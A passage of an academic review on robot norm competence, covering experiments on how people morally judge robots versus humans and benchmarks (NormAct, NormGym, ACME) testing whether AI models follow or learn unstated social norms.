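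This works best for behavior that the hospital has already tested and doesn't expect to change. It helps less when a nurse wants to correct the robot at the bedside. If the nurse says to keep quiet whenever this patient is asleep, the language model may generate a reply agreeing to this while the policy keeps responding to the lights. In the Tufts system, by contrast, such an instruction becomes a norm that the planner uses.

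A designer could instead have one language model choose and describe the robot's actions, so that the nurse's words could affect both the actions and the descriptions. The model's stated reasons might still differ from the actual causes of its choices. A tester could check for this by changing one fact at a time, for example by dimming the lights while the patient is awake and then brightening them while the patient sleeps.

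Malle leaves open whether language models can represent graded norms for particular communities and contexts, and update them from feedback. Malle's project controls a robot with behavior trees, branching structures of conditions and actions that people can inspect. Human teachers refine the trees by adding actions, changing priorities and introducing new contexts, so a correction changes the structure that controls the robot.

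## Do people judge robots by norms or by outcomes?

Arnold and colleagues want robots to explain their actions by citing norms because they think people judge actions by norms. If people judged robots mainly by results, a robot could satisfy them by producing good results, even if it had no norms to cite, and a reward for those results might be all it needed. Psychologists have tested how people judge robots mostly with written stories in which a human or a robot makes the same decision and participants rate it.

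### Norms about outcomes

Suppose a hospital requires its robot to take whichever route is likely to get the most people out in a fire. This norm is about outcomes, but someone who criticizes the robot for taking another route is still judging it by a norm. The criticism would still apply even if the required route turned out to be full of unforeseeable smoke.

Suppose two robots turn a corner faster than the hospital allows. One meets nobody, and the other knocks over a visitor. Both robots behaved the same way, so anyone who blames the second robot more is responding to the outcome, an effect philosophers call moral luck.

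A robot's intention is also distinct from the outcome of its action. A robot may block a doorway because its battery has died or because it intends to stop a patient from leaving. The doorway is blocked either way, but people may judge the two robots very differently.

To show that outcomes themselves affect how people judge robots, an experiment has to change the outcome while keeping the robot's conduct and intention the same. Most studies in this field change the robot's decision, which changes the outcome too.

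### The runaway mine train

The longest series of studies uses a version of the trolley problem. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is checking the rails in a coal mine and notices a train that has no brakes and is carrying four miners. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill them. If the agent switches it to a side rail, the four will live, but the train will kill one miner working there with a headset on.

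*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports the first two experiments, which had 316 participants in total. People expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed it more than the human if it didn't. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for the human too, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

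This result could mean that people judge robots by outcomes and humans by rules, or that they hold robots to a norm of saving the most lives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because, in the story, switching the train is certain to save four miners, so a robot that follows the norm always gets the better outcome.

The difference between how people judge humans and robots has also been hard to establish. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) asked 200 people the same questions and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction. The difference was stronger when the person on the track was a relative of the agent.

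Readers of the original story had to imagine the robot for themselves. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), added drawings of a human, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a stationary AI. They ran three experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 participants. These are the average blame ratings for the human and the mechanical robot in the two experiments that found a difference, on a slider that ran from no blame to the most blame possible:

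| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 3, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 3, with a picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The human gets much more blame for acting than for doing nothing, while the robot gets about the same for both, or slightly more for doing nothing. But this pattern is fragile. In Experiment 1, it disappeared when the story described the agent as directing the train "toward the single miner". It did not replicate in Experiment 2, even with neutral wording. In Experiment 3, the reported p-value for the text-only groups is 0.031, but the published test statistic gives about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test. The p-value for the groups with a picture was 0.08.

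Participants' blame ratings for the humanoid robot followed the same pattern as those for a human. Malle and colleagues tentatively concluded that people find the sacrifice more acceptable from a robot only if the robot looks mechanical. But a direct comparison of the two robots in Experiment 1 found no significant difference (p = 0.11).

The robot's average blame ratings are also hard to interpret, because between 23% and 35.5% of participants in each experiment rejected artificial agents as targets of blame. Many of them set the slider to zero, which lowered the average but didn't mean they approved of what the robot did. Fewer people, 12% to 17%, objected to calling a machine's decision morally wrong, and there was no significant difference between the patterns of wrongness judgments for the human and the mechanical robot in any of the three experiments.

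Participants did not always trust an agent less when they blamed it more. In Experiment 1, they blamed the repairman more if he switched the train than if he stood back, but they also rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy. A designer could therefore use these results to favor switching if the goal is for people to rely on a robot, or standing back if the goal is for them not to blame it.

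Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, distinguished judgments about norms from blame. They first asked participants whether switching the train was permissible, then revealed the agent's decision and asked how much blame it deserved. A norm judgment is about what an agent in that position may do. Blame also depends on whether the agent meant to cause what happened, could have prevented it and had good reasons. They therefore expected norms for robots to differ between Japan and the United States, but blame to be much the same.

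Their first experiment analyzed answers from 503 people in Japan. Of those who read about a robot, 16.3% rejected it as a target of moral judgment, about half the average of 32.0% in the 2016 experiments. The second experiment tested both countries at once and found that the norms people applied to robots differed somewhat between them. But in both countries, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found this pattern, though it used different methods.

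By 2025 Malle's group had completed thirteen studies of the dilemma. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), these show that people hold humans and robots to similar norms, and that the distinctive difference is that people blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. This revises the claim in the 2015 paper's subtitle that people apply different moral norms to the two.

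Komatsu and colleagues suggest why people might blame robots and humans differently even when they hold both to the same norms. People can easily put themselves in the repairman's place and see why he might refuse to kill somebody, but they find it hard to do this with a robot. On this view, they make allowances for the repairman that they don't make for the robot.

A study of drone strikes suggests that these allowances depend on the situation. As Gall and Stanton describe it, participants held a human pilot far more responsible for canceling a strike, which risked a terrorist attack, than for launching it, which risked a child's life. They blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. So people aren't always more lenient toward a human who refrains from killing. They may find a pilot's decision to launch easier to justify, perhaps because carrying out strikes is the pilot's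 job.

### Do people judge machines by results?

Hidalgo and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing, in dozens of scenarios that included car accidents, biased hiring, surveillance and misuse of a national flag. In their statistical models, judgments of machines depended mainly on how much harm people perceived, while judgments of humans depended on harm and intention in combination, so that harm mattered more if it seemed intentional.

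They also found that people tend to think a human either clearly meant to do something or clearly didn't, but give machines moderate ratings for intention. As a result, people excuse humans more than machines for accidents, but less for acts that look deliberate.

This second finding could account for much of the first. Suppose people apply a single formula to everyone:

wrongness = perceived harm × perceived intention

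Let both ratings run from 0 to 1, and take two acts that each cause harm of 0.8, one apparently accidental and the other apparently deliberate. With some made-up intention ratings, the results are:

| Agent | Intention, accident | Wrongness | Intention, deliberate act | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Machine | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

People judge the machine more harshly than the human for the accident and less harshly for the deliberate act, which matches the pattern Hidalgo and colleagues report. Because the machine's intention ratings hardly vary, differences in harm would explain most of the variation in how wrong people rate its actions across many stories. A statistical model would then make it look as if people judge machines by harm, even though they were using the same rule for both agents.

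One of the book's results doesn't fit this explanation. Participants judged humans more harshly than machines in stories about unfairness, and judged machines more harshly in stories about physical harm. Differences in perceived intention explain most of the gap for unfairness but not the gap for physical harm, so people may hold machines to a stricter standard when they injure somebody.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested a related idea by varying how much agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel) a machine appeared to have. People judged machines more as they judge humans when they perceived more agency, but perceiving more experience did not have this effect. The single formula would predict this if people think a machine that can plan can also have definite intentions.

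Feelings may still affect other judgments. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) told people different background stories about robots and humans that had done something wrong. People thought robots with an emotional background story knew more about morality than other robots. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and lists human-like behavior and cultural context among the factors that lead people to see machines as moral agents.

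Perceived harm also differs from an action's outcome. More harmful stories usually describe more serious violations, such as injuring a person rather than offending one, so someone who judged only by norms would also condemn them more strongly. Stories about risky decisions come closer to testing the effect of outcomes, because the same gamble can succeed or fail. Hidalgo and colleagues report that people are unforgiving of AI that takes a risk and fails.

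But a bad result can also make people blame a machine less. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which people were less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a bad outcome makes people look for someone they can more easily hold responsible, such as the human who created the AI.

### Rescue, rationing and medicine

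In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that people judged a robot in a story more favorably when it saved one innocent accident victim than when it saved the two people who had caused the accident. The robot had to rescue somebody, so it couldn't avoid the choice by doing nothing. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference. If people wanted robots to get the best results, they would presumably want them to save as many lives as possible. Participants did favor saving two people over one when all the victims were equally to blame.

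People seem to want a robot to rescue the innocent first and otherwise to rescue as many people as it can. They could still be judging it by outcomes if they value innocent lives more. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) describes an emergency at sea caused by two drunk people. People thought badly of a rescue robot that saved the two drunk people instead of the innocent victim, but they didn't judge a human lifeguard more harshly for either choice. Each choice had the same outcome whether a robot or a human made it, so outcomes alone can't explain the difference, even if innocent lives count for more.

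Chen and Xie cite experiments by Kneer and Viehoff (2025) on rationing scarce resources. Participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than that a human should. This also differs from the early trolley results of 2015, in which people seemed to want robots to be more utilitarian than humans.

In a set of studies on euthanasia, people approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. Bonnefon introduces these studies alongside Malle's thirteen trolley studies in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*. He takes the two papers, which together report more than 20 studies, as a sign of how much testing a satisfactory theory will need.

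Some of this disapproval may be of machines making decisions at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found in nine studies that people didn't want machines to make morally relevant driving, legal, medical or military decisions, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. But the aversion doesn't extend to every decision. Laakasuo reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's. They accept both human and robot nurses disobeying an order that might violate a patient's autonomy.

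These judgments seem to reflect role obligations, since they concern who may make a decision as well as which decision is best. A designer who rewarded a hospital robot only for patient outcomes would leave these obligations out. The designer could add a penalty for making decisions that belong to a doctor, but would first have to find out which decisions people reserve for humans.

### When people think about the programmers

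The robot in the mine-train story seems to make its own decisions. Chen and Xie tested what happens when the story mentions the people who programmed it. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States in August 2025 and divided them into four groups. Everyone answered two yes-or-no questions about sending the train toward the single miner:

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
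|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it to do so | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants were equally likely to judge the action permissible for the repairman and the robot, and the 5.6-point gap on whether each should act was not significant. This agrees with the thirteen studies from Malle's group. Mentioning that the company's engineers had programmed the robot reduced the share who thought its action permissible by 9.2 percentage points (p = 0.029) and the share who thought it should act by 10.4 points (p = 0.008).

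The robot does the same thing in both versions, and the same miners live and die, so the outcome can't explain the drop. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may object that programming a robot to sacrifice someone turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, or they may object to giving the decision to a machine at all. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort participants' written reasons. Objections to robots making life-or-death decisions were the main or secondary theme in 7.6% of answers about the robot and in 12.4% when the story mentioned its programmers. This gives some support to the second explanation, but the share fell to 5.6% among people who judged the engineers.

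Chen and Xie describe the change as a marked shift toward rule-based judgment. That seems too strong, since more than 60% of every group still favored the sacrifice. On the question of what should be done, neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from the repairman. A study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in permissibility of this size. Chen and Xie had about 250, so a replication with groups that size could easily miss it.

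Across the four groups, 89 people said that the sacrifice was impermissible but that the agent should make it anyway. These judgments are consistent with a planner that weighs violations, since it counts even the best option in a dilemma as a violation. A robot explaining itself to these participants would do better to admit the violation than to claim that it had done nothing wrong.

People also consider the humans around the machine in other settings. Hidalgo and colleagues found that when an organization delegates work to AI, people tend to place responsibility higher up the chain of command. In a study by Arnestad and colleagues, described by Bonnefon, people partly excused a self-driving car for a crash if a human had the option of taking manual control, even when there was no time to use it and the option therefore didn't affect the car's behavior or the outcome.

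Chen and Xie conclude that designers have three possible standards: the norms for a human in the situation, the norms for an AI in the same situation, and the norms for someone who programs an AI to deal with it. This is a problem for robots that learn by watching people, because human behavior is evidence of the norms for humans. If people expect an AI to ration resources more fairly than a person would, a robot that copied its human colleagues perfectly would still disappoint them. Giving a robot explicit norms doesn't by itself avoid the problem. In Malle's study of eight everyday scenes, participants listed what "one" is supposed to do, and someone would still have to check whether the same norms apply to a robot.

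The experiment can't show whether people would prefer a robot with explicit norms or one trained on rewards. The story said that engineers had programmed the robot, but not whether they wrote rules or trained it on data. Chen and Xie suspect that people might judge written rules more strictly, because rules seem more deliberate.

### Robots that break norms in person

Researchers can't stage a mine accident, so studies with physical robots use minor violations. Komatsu and colleagues cite research that found about two thirds of people held a robot morally accountable for a mild moral violation during a social interaction. That is close to the share who were willing to blame the imaginary robot in the mine, which suggests that people treat physical robots as moral agents too.

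*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers for military decisions, reviews work showing that robots that cheat or behave rudely make people uncomfortable and less willing to rely on them. The reaction to rudeness is useful evidence that people judge robots partly by norms, because rudeness does little material harm and we would expect a weak reaction if people cared only about results. It isn't decisive, because people may reasonably expect a rude robot to do its job badly too. The paper also warns that most of the evidence on moral decisions comes from single encounters in laboratories. A nurse who worked with a rude robot every day might get used to it or resent it more.

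How a robot explains a violation can also affect trust, as the experiments on justifications found.

### Which findings conflict

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that kept it, and that this difference was the same for humans and machines. In a third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was the machine. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that robots get more blame than humans for doing nothing in the mine. In the mine every option breaks a norm, so people have to consider the agent's reasons, and they may find it easier to think of good ones for a human. People have less need to weigh reasons when one agent has kept the norm and another has broken it.

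The two results on humanoid robots are also compatible. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki study in which people judged decisions by humanoid robots as less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. Malle's team had found that people blame humanoid robots in the same pattern as humans. Both results would hold if, for example, people gave a humanoid robot 10 points more blame than a human whether it acted or did nothing. The robot would get more blame overall, but the gap between acting and doing nothing would be the same as for the human.

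Other conflicts are harder to reconcile. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment that compared the trolley dilemma with the footbridge dilemma, in which the agent saves people by pushing someone into the trolley's path. Participants thought an AI's action was less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's in the trolley dilemma, but saw no difference in the footbridge dilemma. However, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that the 2015 participants had thought the sacrifice more permissible for a robot. Chen and Xie also summarize research that found the opposite pattern across the two dilemmas, with similar expectations for humans and robots when the death is a side effect, as in the trolley dilemma, and different expectations when the agent uses the victim as a means, as in the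 footbridge dilemma.

Studies of car crashes disagree as well. Gall and Stanton cite one in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an accident, and another in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it. In each study the severity was the same for human and machine, so judging by results alone can't explain either finding. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, also describes the evidence as mixed. In one study it reviews, based on real cases in which AI had broken moral norms, people judged the AI significantly less harshly than humans. In several others, artificial agents got as much blame as humans or more.

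### Separating norms from results

A better experiment would start with a norm that people agree on, so that the robot could clearly keep it or break it. Suppose a hospital robot carries trays through a doorway where everybody is supposed to stop and let others go first. Researchers could vary whether the robot stops and, separately, whether a visitor gets hurt. If people cared only about the norm or only about the result, and gave 50 points of blame for a failure, the ratings would be:

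| What the robot does | What happens | Only the norm counts | Only the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Nobody is hurt | 0 | 0 |
| Stops | A visitor bruises a knee | 0 | 50 |
| Doesn't stop | Nobody is hurt | 50 | 0 |
| Doesn't stop | A visitor bruises a knee | 50 | 50 |

Real answers would probably fall in between. Suppose the average ratings, from top to bottom, were 5, 15, 40 and 60. Failing to stop would raise the mean rating by 40 points, from 10 to 50, and the injury would raise it by 15, from 22.5 to 37.5. In this example both the norm and the result affect the ratings, but the norm matters more.

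The researchers would then repeat the study with a human porter. If outcomes matter more when people judge machines than when they judge humans, the injury should add more blame for the robot than for the porter. If it adds 15 points for both, people are equally sensitive to the outcome, even if they blame one more than the other overall.

The story would need to state the risk of injury in advance, since people may otherwise take a bruised knee as evidence that the robot was careless. To test whether intention matters, some participants could read that the robot failed to stop because a sensor broke, and others that it chose not to stop in order to save time. Participants should say what the robot ought to do before they learn what happened, as in Komatsu's study, and rate blame and trust separately afterwards. They should also be able to answer that a robot can't deserve blame, so that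 the researchers don't mistake that view for approval of what the robot did.

The same method could test a norm about outcomes. In a new version of the mine story, switching the train would have a 90% chance of saving the four miners. Some participants would read that the switch worked and the miners lived, and others that it jammed and all four died. People should judge both robots alike if they hold the robot to a norm of giving the most miners the best chance, but should judge the robot whose switch jammed much more harshly if they go by the result. Researchers could also try the doorway study with a real robot if they replaced the bruised knee with a dropped tray.

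## How well do robots and AI models follow unstated norms?

A hospital robot can stop at a doorway to let people through only if it recognizes that the norm applies there. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought machines could not yet recognize who is doing what in which role. Since then, developers have built large vision-language models, which can turn a picture of a room and a written instruction into a plan. These models have learned from a great deal of text about queues, guests and bedrooms, but they have no separate store of norms to consult. If they follow norms reliably anyway, there is less reason to build one.

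Norm competence includes recognizing norms, acting on them, learning new ones, settling conflicts among them and answering for violations. The experiments so far mostly cover the first three.

### Household tasks with an unstated norm

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach its goal with or without breaking a norm. In one, the instruction is to go to a trash bin across the road. A crosswalk is in view, but the instruction doesn't mention it. The model gets a picture from the agent's viewpoint and a second picture with the objects numbered. It then chooses, for up to three rounds, from a fixed list of actions such as taking an object, speaking to somebody or waiting.

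One evaluator checks whether the agent reached the goal. Another checks the whole sequence of actions for violations, so an agent that leaves the crosswalk fails the norm check even if it reaches the bin. The model's written reasons do not affect the score.

The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene under three conditions. The first gave only the goal. The second added a broad category of norm, such as "Please follow traffic rules". The third stated the rule itself, such as using the crosswalk. These are the averages for the three models:

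| Condition | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Category named | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Rule stated | 63.8% | 50.6% |

When given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials and broke the norm in about 70% of those. Gemini 3 Pro reached the most goals, 77.6%, but followed the norm in only 21.6% of scenes. The other two models averaged about 62% for reaching goals and 26% for following the norm.

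Naming the category raised compliance by 19 percentage points, and stating the rule added another 20. The averages hide large differences among the eleven tasks, which Zhao and colleagues group into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Task | Goal only | Category named | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Crossing the road | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Public rules | Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
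| Etiquette and interaction | Not interrupting | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Etiquette and interaction | Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Etiquette and interaction | Approaching before talking | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
| Resource responsibility | Turning off a faucet | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Resource responsibility | Returning a shared object | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Resource responsibility | Washing a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
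| Privacy and ownership | Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Privacy and ownership | Respecting belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Social relationships | Giving priority to an elder | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |

The two scores of zero may occur because the model stops once it has done what the instruction asked. The agent has to put the mop back after cleaning the floor and wash the bowl after eating the bread, but the model decides when the task is complete. People would still object to a robot that left a mop in the hallway, but stopping too early is a different fault from not knowing where mops belong.

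Stating the rule made almost no difference in the road-crossing task, so the agents probably have trouble finding the crosswalk or planning a route over it. In the interruption task, the agent is lost and should ask directions from somebody who isn't in a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance but lowered the share of trials that satisfied both the norm and the goal, from 56.0% to 42.7%. Some agents presumably avoided interrupting anyone by not getting directions.

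### Why the models miss norms they know

To find out what the models lacked, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help. One was a description of the relevant facts, such as that several people were standing in an ordered line. Another was a set of five general norms that a search program retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for everyday situations. The last was a short note from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that the researchers had trained to describe a scene and name a norm for it.

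| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category named | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Facts described | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| NormPredictor's note | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Describing the facts helped nearly as much as stating the rule, which suggests that Gemini already had the relevant knowledge but didn't connect it with what the picture showed. But some descriptions included more than facts. The bedroom description told the model to consider whether it should enter, which comes close to stating the norm.

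The retrieved norms barely helped, but the researchers didn't check whether the five norms were relevant to the scene, so the result may not count against giving robots a store of norms. In Malle's design, the robot would also have to recognize its context before looking up any norms, and that step failed here.

NormPredictor shows how much that step has improved since 2019. Its notes named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes. It was right every time in the task about giving priority to an elder, but that task's instruction mentions a grandparent. In the queue task, where it had to detect that people were standing in line, it was right only 34% of the time. Its training images covered the same eleven tasks, so these figures don't show how it would handle norms outside those tasks.

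Other designers add a check outside the model that plans the robot's actions. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *WSM-Aware HRI*, a language model lists the assumptions behind an instruction, such as that the speaker has the authority to give it. The system then checks these assumptions against sensor readings, access records and norms before the robot acts. Zhang's team evaluated it on ten everyday cases, which is too few to estimate how often it would miss a problem.

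NormAct's scores don't show how a model represents a norm. An agent that uses the crosswalk when the rule is in its instructions may just be following instructions. A low score without the rule doesn't mean the model lacks the norm, since a description of the scene was often enough to bring it out. Because a norm applies in every scene, a model that always asked before touching anything would do well on the belongings task even if it couldn't tell a friend's drink from its own. Adding matching scenes where the norm doesn't apply, such as a kitchen where the host has said to take anything, would test whether the model responds to the norm's conditions.

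### Norms that no model could have read about

A model that waits its turn in a simulated queue may be drawing on thousands of descriptions of queues. To test whether models can learn a norm, researchers need norms that aren't in the training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, made up 50 arbitrary ones, like the "silly rule" about harmless berries in the experiments of Köster and colleagues. They fall into four families:

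| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Everyone may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | People in orange, green and blue shirts sit in different areas |

The model controls a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid, with errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Scripted characters go about their own errands. All but one know the café's unstated norm, and a red X marks anyone who breaks it. The model has 200 steps to work out the norm, and at each step it chooses a move and writes down its current guess.

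The researchers then freeze the guess and test the newcomer in the same café and in a new place, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes both parts of its errand without once breaking the norm. A planner that doesn't know the norm never succeeds, so any success must come from what the newcomer has learned.

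| Agent | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| Deep reinforcement learning, better version | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The two leading models kept most of their success in new places, so they had learned more than a safe path through one café. GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when told the norm, which means most of its failures came from not working the norm out. For the human figure, fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25. Li and colleagues reported only the best attempt at each norm because they wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, so the figure isn't an average for human ability. The benchmark predates the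 newest models, which may well score higher.

A reward can make following a norm the best policy without making that policy easy to learn. The reinforcement learner trained for a million steps on each norm, with 10 points for each goal and a penalty of 20 for each violation. Following the norm would have earned the most points, but the learner rarely finished without a violation. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed every errand.

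The models' guesses about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else get a red X, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other characters do this 173 times without a red X, but dropped the guess only when it received a red X itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and their own violations. A care robot that learned as these models do would have to offend the residents to discover their rules, and real communities seldom mark every violation as promptly as the café does.

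Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training method, which had the model choose permissible actions and judge other people's, raised its success rate in the café from 0% to 13.7%. The model still hardly revised its guesses after watching others.

A model that only copies other characters could appear to have learned a norm. To test for this, the researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the two that forbade using a door. In one of those cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. With help from the red marks, the model could usually distinguish the norm from the shared habit.

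### What the models wrote down

NormGym partly shows how a model represents a norm, because the model has to put its guess into words. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules. Of all its rules, 43% were invented and another 29% repeated the task instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partly correct, but it succeeded less often than Claude.

A model can follow a norm even when most of the rules it states are wrong. If it states the true norm and adds three needless rules, only a quarter of its rules are correct, but it can still behave perfectly if the extra ones only cause detours. In one case, Claude correctly described how a queue bent to the left, then added an exit route and several forbidden areas that didn't exist. Its behavior could still be acceptable, but its account of the local norms would mislead anyone who asked.

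The written guess is also the only thing the models carry from the learning phase into the tests. It is a simple explicit norm representation, a sentence or two outside the neural network that a person could read and correct. The results therefore can't show that a model acquires norm competence without such a separate store. A fairer test would let the model keep its full history but write nothing down. Even then, good behavior wouldn't show whether the network had formed a general rule or was comparing each new situation with remembered ones.

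### A game at a crossing

Some norms concern timing, such as who goes first when two people reach a doorway together. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of coordination with a computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the driver ends up with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

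From 3,456 games among 96 people, the researchers extracted three principles that distinguished good games from bad ones:

- Outcome predictability: it becomes clear early who will go first. A neural network estimates the chances that the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first or they collide, and the researchers measure the uncertainty with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Equal chances give about 1.58 bits, while chances of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 0.57.
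- Value alignment: one player yields and the other goes. The researchers give each player an angle from 0° (wholly selfish) to 90° (wholly altruistic). In good games the two angles add up to about 90°, such as 30° and 60°.
- Advantage awareness: the player with the better starting position, the higher speed or less to lose tends to go first.

The researchers then wrote these principles into prompts for five language models and compared the results with those from three other prompts. One described only the game, one told the model to infer the other player's intentions first, and one told it to put avoiding collisions ahead of winning. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy how one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played under each prompt. These networks played against 24 new participants.

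The network trained on the three principles did best. The players' combined score in its games was nearly four times that with the plain prompt and 43% higher than in games between two people. It was also 51% higher than with the prompt about intentions, but only 12% higher than with the prompt about collisions, so simple caution accounts for much of the gain. The prompt with the three principles also contained more information, since it included running values for the uncertainty and the angles, while the others gave only positions, speeds and arrival times.

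Networks that imitated human players didn't match it in simulated games. Those trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on all the human games, probably because they never saw anyone recover from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that an AI system needs an explicit representation of the norms behind successful coordination, and that imitation and task rewards are not enough.

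In a supplementary experiment that complicates this, they trained two reinforcement learners, one rewarded only for the task and one also rewarded for predictability, complementary angles and the players' joint welfare. The second scored highest of the ten strategies they compared. A norm can evidently work as part of a reward function once somebody has identified it, much as in Bicchieri's formula. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the three principles, because the second learner's reward also doubled the weight on collision risk and had no separate term for advantage.

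The networks that played against people contained no written principles either. They took in positions and speeds and output a new speed. The principles were written in the prompt of the model they copied. This is good evidence that a system can keep a behavior without the written principles behind it, though the networks couldn't explain why they slowed down.

It is also doubtful that all three principles are norms in the sense of things people demand of each other. The researchers found them by comparing scores and didn't ask players what they expected or resented. They encouraged the car to be more assertive because it loses less in a collision, but on a real street many people would expect the driver to take more care for that reason. The participants also believed the arrangement was the same as in the earlier games between people, so the results don't show how they would treat a player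 they knew to be a machine.

### Passing on the left or on the right

Robots that move among pedestrians have mostly acquired norms in simpler ways, through penalties, rewards or human demonstrations. Each method can fail when the setting changes. A robot that always keeps a fixed distance may freeze in a crowd, and one that always keeps to the right will get in the way where people keep left.

In *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected data to show how much these norms vary. Eight teams in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany recorded 29 hours of people steering robots through crowds. Cameras above seven of the sites recorded another 43.5 hours of pedestrians, about 72,000 paths in all.

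Pedestrians in Germany and the United States strongly tended to pass one another on the right. Those in Singapore and at a museum in Japan tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but this tendency was less clear in narrow corridors. People left less room at their sides in corridors than in open spaces. Walking speed depended more on the site than on the layout, and was low in the museum, where visitors stop to look at exhibits.

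A designer could handle the difference between countries by storing two norms, or by adding the country to the state and reversing the sign of a penalty. The narrow corridors are harder to handle because people squeeze past on either side, so a firm rule to keep left would be too rigid. A robot that learned its policy from local demonstrations might fit in better.

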